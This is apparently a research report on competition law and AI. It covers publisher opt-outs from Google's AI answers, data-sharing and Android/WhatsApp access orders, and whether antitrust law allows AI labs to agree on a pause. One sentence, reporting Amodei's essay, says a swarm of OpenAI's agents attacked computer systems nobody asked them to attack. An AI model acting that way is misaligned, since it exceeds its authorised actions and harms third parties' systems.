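Suppose that 100,000 people a month search for how to prune roses, and that 4,000 of them would click on the top result, a gardening magazine's page, if there were no AI answer. If the answer reduces clicks on the top result by a third, as Ahrefs first estimated, the magazine keeps about 2,700 visits. If 1% of searchers click on a link inside the answer, the rate Pew found, and those 1,000 clicks are split equally among five sites, including the magazine's, it gets another 200 visits, or about 2,900 in all.

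If the magazine opts out alone, it loses the 200 visits and gets none of the 1,300 back, because Google's answer now draws on a rival's page about roses. If every gardening site opted out, Google might be unable to write a good answer, and the magazine could return to 4,000 visits. Each site would be better off if they all opted out, but loses by going first. The sites cannot safely agree to opt out together, since an agreement among competitors to withhold supply could itself break cartel rules.

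The page-level control will most help publishers with material that nobody else has. If a newspaper is the only source for an investigation, or a review site is the only one to have tested a certain washing machine, withholding the page may prevent Google from answering well. But the advantage may last only a few hours, because other sites can report the same facts in their own words and Google can use those reports instead.

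Refusing training is much easier, because it does not affect a site's place in Search and the publisher's only immediate loss is its appearance in Gemini and Google's other AI products. However, one publisher's articles are a tiny part of a large model's training data, so refusing gives it little bargaining power unless many publishers refuse or Google particularly needs its archive.

The CMA heard most of these objections before it decided. Publishers told it that the prominence of AI Overviews might make them feel unable to opt out. The CMA replied that the rule would still improve their bargaining position, because Google would have a reason to offer something for content it could lose. This is plausible for a national newspaper or a large specialist publisher, but less so for the thousands of small sites whose content Google could easily replace.

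KGI (2026), a Georgetown University institute, told the CMA that the regulator's whole package of proposed rules could change market shares only marginally. If that is right, publishers will depend on Google for some time, and the opt-out will have to work despite that.

Evidence about this should appear in 2027. Google must report to the CMA every six months for the first year on how many publishers use each control, and must publish at least a summary. Low use could mean that publishers are content with AI answers or that they are afraid to opt out of them. The CMA also plans to track traffic and the number of deals between Google and publishers, which would help show which explanation is right.

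### Google's payments to about 100 publishers

Google already pays some publishers. The day after the Commission opened its case, Google announced a pilot with publications including *The Guardian*, *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post*, partly to test AI summaries on their Google News pages. By September 2026, it was also running the larger pilot with roughly 100 publishers, in which it pays for contributions to AI answers. The amounts are not public.

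The pilot fits the CMA's theory that a publisher who can opt out will get an offer to stay in. The CMA's notes explicitly allow Google to negotiate with publishers about how they use the controls, so Google is allowed to pay a publisher not to opt out. The CMA intends to treat such deals as a sign that its rule is working.

But Google chooses whom to pay. It has the most reason to pay publishers whose absence would damage its answers, and those publishers can also most credibly threaten to leave. Once it has deals with them, the remaining publishers have even less bargaining power, because Google's answers can draw on the paid content. A hundred publishers is also a small number, given that the French magazine union alone represents 80 companies with 220 online titles.

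The payments could hurt Google in the European case. The Commission needs a benchmark to show that paying nothing is unfair, and until now it has had to look mainly at what other AI companies pay. If Google pays a German magazine for its contribution to AI Overviews, a comparable magazine that gets nothing has a better argument that it is being treated unfairly. Google can say that the paid publishers supply something extra, or that payments in an experimental pilot don't reflect a market price. The strength of this reply depends on the terms of the contracts, which the Commission can demand to see.

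### Japan: dependence instead of dominance

The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) could apply the ban on abuse of a superior bargaining position. Under its guidelines, a company has a superior position over a partner if losing the relationship would damage the partner's business so badly that the partner has to accept very unfavourable terms. The JFTC considers four things:

- how much of the partner's business depends on the company;
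- the company's position in its market;
- whether the partner could switch to somebody else;
- any other facts that show why the partner needs the relationship.

For example, a regional newspaper might get half its online readers from Google and most of its online income from advertising. Losing those readers would cut that income by perhaps a third. The newspaper could not replace them through Yahoo Japan, the country's other big search site, which used Google's search technology for years. A large national newspaper with a million paying subscribers would depend less on Google, so the JFTC might judge the same terms differently for the two papers.

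The authority must then show that the company used its position to impose a disadvantage that is unjust by normal business standards. Taking content without payment, or changing the terms of use without real negotiation, could qualify. A publisher might still face a version of the obstacle that defeated Chegg and Penske, because the Japanese ban protects partners in a continuing business relationship. Yahoo Japan's news portal clearly has such a relationship with its suppliers, because it licenses their articles under contract. It is less clear whether Google has one with a newspaper that it only indexes.

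In December 2025 the Japan Fair Trade Commission announced an inquiry into the use of news in AI search. The inquiry reportedly covers Google, Microsoft, Yahoo Japan's owner LY Corporation, OpenAI and Perplexity. In July 2026 the commission surveyed about 370 media companies. Their answers could show how far publishers depend on each service and whether they have tried to negotiate, which a case about abuse of a superior bargaining position would need to establish.

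The inquiry is a study of the market, not a case against a particular company. The JFTC did a similar study in 2023 of what portals paid for news. It found that publishers received an average of 124 yen per thousand page views, with some portals paying about five times as much as others. It warned that low payments could amount to an abuse, but its report did not require anyone to pay more.

If the JFTC found an abuse, the fine might be trivial, because for this offence it is 1 per cent of the company's trade with the partners it wronged. A company that bought 1 billion yen of articles a year would owe 10 million yen for each year of abuse, and one that paid nothing for the articles might owe almost nothing. An order to change the terms would matter far more to publishers than the fine.

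### South Korea: a complaint without a decision

In April 2025 the Korean Association of Newspapers complained to the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) that Naver had used member newspapers' articles for AI without fair payment. The complaint came months before the European Commission and the JFTC acted, and it concerned a Korean company rather than Google.

The newspapers have some advantages over the American publishers. Many of them supply Naver with articles under contract, so they can point to an agreement whose terms Naver wrote. They can also allege abuse of dominance or abuse of a superior bargaining position. Korean law presumes that a company is dominant when it has at least half of a market, as Naver probably does in Korean search. For a claim about bargaining position, the KFTC could collect the same kind of figures about newspapers and Naver as it did about motels and booking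 apps.

A complaint to the KFTC could also avoid a problem in the broadcasters' lawsuit against Naver, where the judges want the broadcasters to identify the articles that Naver copied. The KFTC can demand Naver's records, and it could order better contract terms for all newspapers without calculating each one's loss.

The KFTC is not publicly known to have done either. More than nineteen months after the complaint, it has announced no charge, settlement or order against Naver over news and AI. It may be waiting for the Seoul court's decision of 4 February 2027. If the judges found that Naver's terms allowed it to train on the broadcasters' news, the newspapers could argue that this made the terms unfair. If the judges found otherwise, the newspapers could rely on the ruling in their own lawsuits and would need the KFTC less.

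### Orders compared

Publishers cannot yet enforce anything as a result of the Commission's investigation, the Japanese inquiry or the Korean complaint. The British rule already lets them refuse most uses of their future content and entitles them to data on their traffic and proper attribution. None of the four authorities has ordered Google or Naver to pay for content in AI search, delete an article from a trained model, or stop offering AI answers. The French authority went further on payment, with its 2020 order to negotiate and its 2024 fine.

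Britain was faster mainly because its law requires less proof. The CMA took eight months from designating Google to imposing a binding rule. Unless Google settles, the Commission has to prove an abuse, and its finding has to withstand an appeal. However, the Commission can fine Google for past conduct, whereas the British rule applies only to conduct after the deadline.

The British rule may also have more effect abroad than the other three authorities' work has had at home. The CMA's order covers only answers shown in the UK, but Google is extending its new search control to other countries. The small newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi that asked Judge Mehta for an opt-out from AI Overviews lost their case in March 2026, but less than three months later Google promised the same kind of opt-out to publishers everywhere.

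## 2025 to 2026: orders to open data and distribution to rival AI services

Publishers want Google to leave their articles out of its AI answers or pay for them. Google's competitors in AI want access to things Google controls, mainly its search records and the phones and browsers through which people reach an assistant. Judges and regulators have given these competitors more help than they have given publishers. Between September 2025 and July 2026, a US judge and the European Commission each ordered Google to share search data with rivals, including AI companies. The Commission also ordered Google to open Android, and Meta to open WhatsApp, to rival assistants.

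### Judge Mehta's remedies

Google paid phone makers, browser companies and mobile carriers for the exclusive agreements that Judge Mehta held illegal in 2024. About half of all American searches ran through defaults that these agreements covered. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) puts the payments at $26 billion a year. Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022. The brief argues one side of the case but quotes Mehta's rulings at length.

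Mehta announced his remedies on 2 September 2025. Google may no longer make exclusive agreements to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. For example, it cannot require phone makers to install Gemini as a condition of licensing the Play Store, or share revenue with them on condition that their phones carry no other chatbot. Mehta wanted to prevent Google from using the "same anticompetitive playbook" for AI that it had used for search. This was a realistic concern, because a Google executive had testified that in January 2025 the company began paying Samsung to install Gemini.

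Google may still pay to be the default, as long as its partners can change the default every year and choose different defaults for different versions of their software or for private browsing. The government had asked the court to ban such payments and make Google sell Chrome. Mehta refused to order the sale because he considered the link between the illegal agreements and Google's dominance too weak, and the government has not appealed that decision.

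Google must also help its rivals directly. A "qualified competitor" is a company that meets standards for data security and privacy and has a plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising, or against Google's products there. It can obtain:

- a single copy of some of the data in Google's search index, to give it a start in building its own;
- some of the data on users' behaviour that Google uses to improve its search engine;
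- ready-made search results and text advertisements from Google for five years, an arrangement called syndication.

A qualified competitor may use Google's results for at most 40 per cent of its queries in the first year, and the limit falls after that. In the first year, the developer of a chatbot that handled 10 million American searches a day could pass 4 million to Google and would have to answer the rest from its own index or another supplier's. The limit is meant to make rivals build their own search technology.

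### How AI changed the American case

Mehta wrote that the "emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case". AI products had hardly featured in Google's 2023 liability trial. At the 2025 remedies hearing, he heard evidence that chatbots connected to a search index do much the same job as a search engine. An Apple executive testified that AI companies may threaten Google more in the coming years than its present rivals do. Mehta concluded that chatbots had not replaced search engines but could endanger Google's dominance, so AI companies can also be qualified competitors.

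The rise of AI also made Mehta more lenient towards Google. He accepted that a payment ban could stimulate competition, but worried about the harm to the companies that receive the money. He also found continued payments "more palatable now" because AI companies have more money to compete with Google than rival search engines had. OpenAI, for example, could afford to bid against Google for a place on a phone. Mehta said he would reconsider a ban if his other remedies did not restore competition.

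Both sides appealed. Google disputes both the monopoly finding and the remedies. It argues that the remedy should give rivals no more than they would have won without the illegal agreements, and that AI companies should not receive its data because AI was not part of the markets Mehta ruled on. The Justice Department replies that nobody can reconstruct how the market would have developed without ten years of illegal conduct, and that the company responsible should bear that uncertainty. It also points out that Google proposed applying the ban on exclusive deals to its AI products.

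Google's argument about AI has some force, since stopping a company from repeating an offence with a new product is different from giving its data to firms that its old agreements never shut out. But the same appeals court's ruling on a similar question in the Microsoft case favours the government. In 2004 the court upheld an order that made Microsoft disclose technical information to makers of server software, although the illegal conduct had concerned browsers and other programs for personal computers.

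In its cross-appeal, the Justice Department again asks for the payment ban. It argues that Google can use its monopoly profits to keep buying defaults, and that Mehta should have decided what was necessary to restore competition before he considered the harm to Apple and others. The court had not scheduled a hearing when the department filed its brief on 21 October 2026. OpenAI, Microsoft, DuckDuckGo, Apple and Samsung have also filed briefs in the appeal.

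### Search data under the Digital Markets Act

In Europe, Google must share search data under Article 6(11) of the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give rivals access to its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, after anonymising users' personal data. Google has had to comply since March 2024, but hardly anybody bought the dataset it offered.

Rijo (2026) explains why in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*. Google published the data once a quarter, three months after the quarter had ended, so it was on average four and a half months old. It gave no location more precise than the country. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The Commission found that this removed 90 to 100 per cent of unique queries. Rivals need rare queries most, because a small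 search engine gets many searches for the weather but few for a spare part for an old boiler. Google also excluded AI chatbots.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission replaced these terms with its own. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, an applicant must offer a search service in the EU, which can be a chatbot that searches the web. The service must have had at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must also have run there for two years, unless the company is less than two years old and has raised more than €50 million. The rules exclude companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses serious cybersecurity or data-protection risks. OpenAI added search to ChatGPT in October 2024, so that service should reach the two-year mark before sharing begins in January 2027.

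The daily records contain:

- the text of the query, with its language, the type of device and an approximate location;
- the addresses of the pages that Google showed, and where each one ranked;
- what the user did with the results, with the time spent given only as a range.

The data excludes account details, search histories, exact times and the web addresses of advertisements. Rijo reports that it gives location at the level of a NUTS 3 region, an EU statistical area that usually has between 150,000 and 800,000 inhabitants. The data must be at least seven days old when a rival receives it, which makes it much more recent than Google's quarterly file but too old to help answer questions about the same day's news.

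### How Google must anonymise the queries

Google must first remove usernames, internet addresses, exact times and anything else that could show that two searches came from the same person. A collection of searches can identify someone even without a name. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches under numbered accounts, and reporters from *The New York Times* traced one account to a 62-year-old woman in Georgia. Her searches would appear as unconnected lines in the file the Commission has ordered.

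Google then deletes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as most people's full names, passwords and street addresses. A famous name can stay, as in the Commission's example of a search for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, where the law protects the identity of the person who searched. Mbappé's name is still personal data, so a company that receives it must follow the EU's data-protection rules.

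Finally, Google makes the remaining details vaguer, or deletes queries, until every user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. The Commission expects 95 per cent of users to be in groups of at least 29,000. If only 300 people in a rural district searched in Finnish on a phone, Google would have to give a wider area for their searches or leave those searches out.

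Someone can still type a revealing sentence in ordinary words, so the Commission added contractual rules. Recipients must keep the data in a separate environment, may not combine it with other datasets or pass it on, and may not try to identify anyone. An independent auditor checks recipients before they receive any data, again within six months, and then every year.

The Commission treats the technical steps and the contracts together as anonymisation, but Google disputes that they are enough. A 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice partly supports the Commission, because it held that whether data counts as personal can depend on whether the recipient could realistically identify anyone. But the contracts would not protect people if hackers broke into a recipient's systems.

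### Price, duration and the ban on training

Recipients pay Google's additional costs of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital used. Google had wanted a price based on the data's value. It can charge more in exceptional cases, such as when a recipient meets the DMA's size thresholds for gatekeepers. ChatGPT's search feature might meet them, since OpenAI reported that the feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025.

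Each recipient pays an equal share of the common costs, so the price depends on how many companies take part. Suppose the system costs €20 million to set up and €5 million a year to run. Over five years, each company would pay €4.5 million if there were ten recipients and €22.5 million if there were two, plus its own connection costs and Google's return on capital. The Commission fixes the set-up share by counting the companies that have applied successfully or started an audit within six months of the decision. If few small search engines come forward early, the price could be too high for those that come later.

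Access lasts up to five years for each recipient, compared with three under Google's old programme. Google's duty lasts as long as its search engine remains designated.

Recipients may use the data only to improve their search services. For example, they may use it to train a system that ranks web pages, but not general-purpose AI models. OpenAI could therefore use the data to help ChatGPT find better sources for its answers, but not to make the underlying model more capable.

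The American and European orders differ in what they give rivals:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Google's illegal monopolization | A standing duty for designated search engines |
| Data from the search index | One copy of some of the data | None |
| Data on users' searches | Some of what Google uses to improve search | Queries, rankings, views and clicks, in daily records |
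| Ready-made search results | For five years, within a falling limit | None; recipients may not systematically copy Google's results |
| AI companies eligible | Yes, with a plan to compete in or with the search markets | Yes, if their chatbot searches the web |

The American order helps a newcomer more at the start, because the newcomer can show Google's results while it builds its own search engine. The European order is more useful to a company that already has an index and needs to learn which pages people find helpful.

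### Android's 11 features

The Commission issued a second decision on the same day, under Article 6(7) of the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper to give other companies the same access to its operating system's features that its own services have. About 60 per cent of mobile users in the EU have Android phones. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on Android, Google had reserved many important features for Gemini. People could install ChatGPT, but they could not wake it with a voice command like "Hey Google" or have it work in their other apps.

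The decision covers 11 features. Some let people start an assistant, such as by holding the home button or saying a wake word. Others give the assistant information, including what is on the screen and, if the user and the app allow it, data that other apps store on the phone. Others let the assistant act for the user. For example, screen automation lets it open a supermarket's app in the background and order everything on a shopping list. Rivals also get equal access to the small AI models that Google installs on Android phones, and can run their own models under the same conditions.

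Google must provide all this for free, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own, and whether or not the user has made the rival assistant the default. It must have most of the features ready by 1 August 2027, and has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

As a concession, the Commission lets Google limit five of the most sensitive features, including screen automation, to assistants that meet standards for privacy, security and integrity. Google and independent bodies will certify the assistants, and must decide within four weeks of an application. The April draft did not contain this scheme, and Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises it for giving Google back some of the control over its rivals that the draft had taken away. The criteria must be objective and Google may not add commercial conditions,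 but Google will write the terms, and a slow or fussy procedure could have much the same effect as a refusal.

### Google's court challenge

Both July decisions are binding, but they carry no fine because they do not accuse Google of breaking the law. Google challenged them at the EU's General Court on 29 September. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said that they would weaken Android's security and make Google share people's search history "without sufficient anonymisation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*.

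An appeal does not suspend a Commission decision, so Google also asked the court to block the sharing of search data until it rules on the appeal. Google's statement in The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) implies that it made no such request about Android. To get the suspension, Google must show that its case is arguable, that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favours suspension. Google can argue that data cannot be taken back once rivals have it. But EU judges normally require harm to the applicant itself, and Google's main argument is about harm to its users. The court is not known to have ruled on the request by early December, a month before the sharing is due to begin.

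### The €890 million in fines

On 23 July, a week after the two decisions on AI, the Commission fined Google for breaching other duties under the DMA. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announces a €460 million fine for favouring Google's own services in search results and a €430 million fine for restricting how app developers can tell Google Play customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The total is roughly 0.25% of Alphabet's annual revenue.

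The search decision concerns Google's shopping, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports and games services, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026). Google had placed them at the top of the page or given them pictures and filters that similar services from other companies did not get. The Commission gave Google 60 days to stop, and Google faces daily penalties if it does not.

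The Commission has not decided how this applies to AI search answers. Google has proposed how to apply the decision's principles to AI Overviews and AI Mode, and talks are continuing. The DMA defines ranking broadly enough to cover prominence in an AI answer, so an answer about trips to Rome that always recommended Google Flights could be a breach. It is harder to say whether Google favours itself by placing its AI answer above the links. The rule applies when a gatekeeper favours one of its services over a rival's similar service, and Google can argue, as it did before Judge Mehta, that the answer is part of Search.

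The Google Play decision lets a developer that sells chatbot subscriptions through its Android app tell customers about a lower price on its own website.

### WhatsApp closes its doors

None of the DMA's duties covered Meta's conduct, so the Commission used the older law on abuse of dominance. Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. Airlines use it to send boarding passes, for example, and AI companies had used it to offer assistants as contacts people could message. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way.

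On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from the interface. Existing providers of these assistants had until 15 January 2026 to leave, after which only Meta AI would remain. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers. Meta said the interface was meant for customer service and that chatbots put too much strain on its systems.

Italy's competition authority acted before the Commission. It had been investigating Meta AI's place in WhatsApp since July 2025, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy while the investigation continued. Meta exempted Italian phone numbers, but soon introduced a charge for each message. On 4 March 2026 Meta readmitted rival assistants across Europe on similar terms.

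The reported prices ranged from about 5 to 13 euro cents a message, depending on the country. An assistant that sent one person ten replies a day would have owed Meta roughly €15 to €40 a month. Most people who use AI assistants pay nothing for them, and the standard paid plans cost around €20 a month. On 9 June Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission therefore treated the fee as equivalent to the ban.

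### The order of 9 June 2026

That day the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) sets out the legal test for such an order. The Commission must find "at first sight" that a company has broken competition law and show an urgent need to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition. It does not have to prove the abuse fully until its final decision.

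The Commission found that WhatsApp had probably dominated messaging in Europe since at least January 2023 and that Meta had cut off access it once gave. A dominant company that has never let rivals use its property normally has to do so only if they cannot compete without it. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Commission can prove an abuse more easily when a company withdraws access it had opened voluntarily. In February 2025 the Court of Justice had relaxed the indispensability requirement in another Italian case, in which Google kept an electric-car charging app off its Android Auto system. The court held that an app maker need not show that access is indispensable if the platform was built for other companies to use.

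The Commission reasoned that the matter was urgent because people are choosing their AI assistants now. If Meta AI were the only assistant on WhatsApp for several years, its rivals might lose users they could never win back, and a ruling in 2029 would come too late. This argument is plausible for small developers that depend on WhatsApp to reach people. It is less convincing for OpenAI, because ChatGPT became the most popular assistant mostly through its own app and website. Meta made the same point when it announced that it would appeal, complaining that the Commission was letting "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it.

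The Commission has rarely used this power. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) describes the order as the first of its kind since 2019, when the Commission ordered the chip maker Broadcom to suspend parts of its contracts with customers. In 2001, the Commission ordered IMS Health, which sold data on German medicine sales, to license its map of sales districts to rivals. The EU court seriously doubted the legal reasoning and suspended the order within months, and the Commission eventually withdrew it.

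The order against Meta lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission could fine it up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover and add daily penalties. When Steptoe wrote, the five days had passed, but nobody had publicly confirmed that rivals were back on WhatsApp. In October the Commission published its full reasoning. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified the ban and that the fees had restored meaningful access.

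### xAI against Apple and OpenAI

Elon Musk's companies xAI and X are seeking a similar result in the United States, where they sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas in August 2025. Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software in 2024 so that Siri could pass difficult questions to it. xAI and X claim that Apple and OpenAI agreed to keep other chatbots out, which denied rival developers the prompts from hundreds of millions of iPhones. They also accuse Apple of holding back xAI's chatbot, Grok, in its App Store rankings. They want billions of dollars in damages.

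The theory closely follows Mehta's reasoning about search, that default placement gives one company the users and data it needs to improve and keeps them from its rivals. xAI should also have less trouble with antitrust standing than the newspapers that sued Google, because it competes directly with OpenAI.

xAI's facts are weaker than the government's were. iPhone owners can download Grok in seconds, and Apple says that it always intended to work with other AI companies. In January 2026 Apple announced that Google's Gemini models would support a new version of Siri, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI had shut rivals out of the iPhone. xAI can respond that Apple adding one more large partner does not help xAI, and that ChatGPT had no rival in that position while people were forming their habits.

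Judge Mark Pittman issued a short order in late 2025 refusing to dismiss the suit, without expressing a view on who was right. At the start of 2026 the two sides were exchanging evidence. If xAI won an injunction as well as damages, Apple might have to offer iPhone users a choice of chatbots, as Google will have to on Android.

### More assistants in more places

All these orders and claims concern deployment. Google cannot reserve Android's best features for Gemini, and Meta cannot keep WhatsApp for Meta AI, but neither faces a new limit on training. The only restriction on training, the European rule against using Google's search data for general-purpose models, binds the companies that receive the data. When Google or Meta loses, other developers get better search results, more users and, through those users, more income to spend on the next model.

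Small companies will not get most of the gain. OpenAI, already one of the leading frontier developers, could benefit from the American judgment, both July decisions and the WhatsApp order. A start-up can use WhatsApp and Android too, but would find it harder to pay for audits and for engineers to process billions of search records. Rivals may also leave shared data unused, as Google's first European dataset shows, so the size of the effect will be unclear until the new dataset is on sale in 2027.

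None of the orders makes access depend on how safe a rival's model is. Android's certification scheme comes closest, because Google may reject an assistant that fails its security standards. An assistant that can read a person's messages and operate their apps could do real damage if a criminal tricked it. If Google rejected one, it would be judging a competitor, and the Commission could ask whether Gemini meets the same standards.

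## 2026: whether competition law forbids AI companies to agree to slow down

Public authorities used the orders on Android, WhatsApp and search data to try to make AI companies compete harder, but some of those companies wanted to compete less on how quickly they build more capable models. By late June 2026 Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A public statement called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the phrase for his own plan.

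In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He conceded that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging", because competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less.

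### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". If four cement makers agreed to shut their kilns for six weeks, cement would become scarcer and more expensive, and an American court would not consider their reasons. This is the per se rule, which Penske wanted Judge Mehta to apply to Google. It normally covers agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, because judges have seen many such agreements and found hardly any that helped customers.

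Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The claimant has to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition in some market. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, such as a product none of them could have made alone. The claimant can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefits. Defendants usually win these cases.

Developers that halted training together would deliver new models later. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might therefore treat a coordinated pause as an output restriction and condemn it without asking about its purpose. The comparison with cement makers agreeing to produce less is imperfect, since nobody buys a training run and existing models would stay on sale. American courts have rarely had the chance to decide whether an agreement to slow down research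 is automatically illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment, but they settled without a trial.

### Why safety has failed as an excuse

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court did not deny that bad engineering can kill people, but it held that Congress had chosen competition, so courts could not excuse a restriction on the ground that competition itself was harmful.

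The Supreme Court took the same view in 2021, when the body that runs American college sports asked for special treatment because its rules served a social purpose. Developers could therefore avoid automatic illegality and still lose under the rule of reason, because preventing a catastrophe is not a benefit to competition. They might argue that customers want safe models and that the pause improved the product, but the Court rejected a similar argument from the engineers, who claimed to be protecting quality.

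Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient with AI because the worst harm would fall on people who never bought the product. That is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but it is less useful in court because judges have refused to weigh benefits to such people.

### What rivals may do together

Competitors face much less legal risk when they set standards or do research together. Judges usually apply the rule of reason to both, and look closely at whether the process was fair. Standards can benefit everyone when experts adopt them through an unbiased procedure. In the 1980s, however, makers of steel electrical conduit paid for about 230 people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic conduit, a cheaper rival that they said was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity in 1988.

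AI developers could use such a procedure to write a common test of, for example, whether a model helps people make biological weapons. If each company then decided for itself what to do with the results, the legal risk would be small. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models.

Congress gave joint research more protection in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, and claimants can recover only their actual losses if the companies notify the government. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that many safety projects could qualify. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, however, so it would protect four developers while they studied a dangerous capability together, but probably not if they also agreed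 to stop training until the study was over.

### Four developers agree to a six-week halt

Suppose four leading developers agree to start no large training runs for six weeks, and let outside inspectors check their data centres. Much depends on how they arrange it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses four versions of a pause that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

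| Version | What makes a developer stop | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | High, and possibly automatic illegality |
| Mutual auditor | Its own contract with an auditor, who stops everyone if one model fails a test | Lower than a pausing agreement, though still real |
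| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | None |

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next large training run by at least six weeks belongs in the first row, and the four developers in the example belong in the second. Using inspectors makes the developers' position worse in one way, because a written commitment with verification and penalties is excellent evidence of an agreement. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective also prove the offence.

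The developers would first try to persuade the judge to apply the rule of reason. They could argue that courts have no experience with such agreements, that the halt affects research and not sales, and that it lasts only six weeks. Their argument would be stronger if the halt served a joint project, for example if all four used the time to test a flaw they had found in each other's models. A promise to stop without a joint project looks much more like the cement makers' deal.

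Under the rule of reason, a claimant would have little trouble proving market power, since the French authority estimates that three developers hold most of the world market for AI agents. Harm would be harder to prove, because models come out late for many reasons and it might be difficult to attribute a six-week delay to the agreement.

The possible damages would still worry a company's lawyers. Suppose a jury decided that the delay cost each of 50 million American subscribers $4. The court would triple the $200 million loss to $600 million, and the claimants could collect the whole sum from any one of the four developers. Even if the federal government promised not to act against the developers, subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue.

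Informal encouragement from Washington would not protect AI companies either. In 1940 oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court answered that only Congress could grant immunity, and that the companies had not used the procedure Congress had provided.

### The same halt under EU law

Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements between companies and would apply to American developers whose halt affected customers in Europe. It mentions agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although the companies had not fixed prices. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

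The halt would probably still fall under Article 101 even if the developers argued that they wanted to make a product safer, while the car makers had colluded to keep one dirty. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled on a plan by Irish beef processors to reduce excess capacity by paying some of their number to close. It held that an agreement can have the object of restricting competition even if it also has a legitimate aim. When an agreement has that object, the Commission need not prove any actual effect on the market.

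But the aim can still count later. Article 101(3) exempts agreements that meet four conditions, and unlike American law it closes the door on no type of agreement in advance. The developers would have to prove all four:

- **Progress.** The halt must improve products or promote technical or economic progress. The developers would need to show what they planned to do in the six weeks, such as fixing a specific flaw that testers had found.
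- **A fair share for consumers.** Users must benefit enough to make up for waiting. The Commission has sometimes counted benefits to society as well. In 2000 it approved an agreement by washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because it valued the environmental gain at more than seven times the extra cost to buyers.
- **Necessity.** The developers must explain why each could not stop alone. They have a good answer, since a company that paused by itself would lose ground to the others. They would also have to justify six weeks instead of three, and a halt to all large runs instead of only the risky ones.
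- **Remaining competition.** The developers may not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the market. They would still compete on price and service, and developers outside the agreement would go on training. A halt with no end date would probably fail here.

Companies can no longer ask the Commission for a formal exemption, as the washing-machine makers did. Since 2004 they have had to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and they risk a fine if they are wrong. The Commission can give informal guidance, as it did in 2020 to makers of generic medicines who wanted to prevent shortages during the pandemic. A six-week halt tied to a known danger has a reasonable chance of being allowed under EU law, and a better chance than in an American court.

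### Consumers sue over a slowdown

On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down the improvement of their products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

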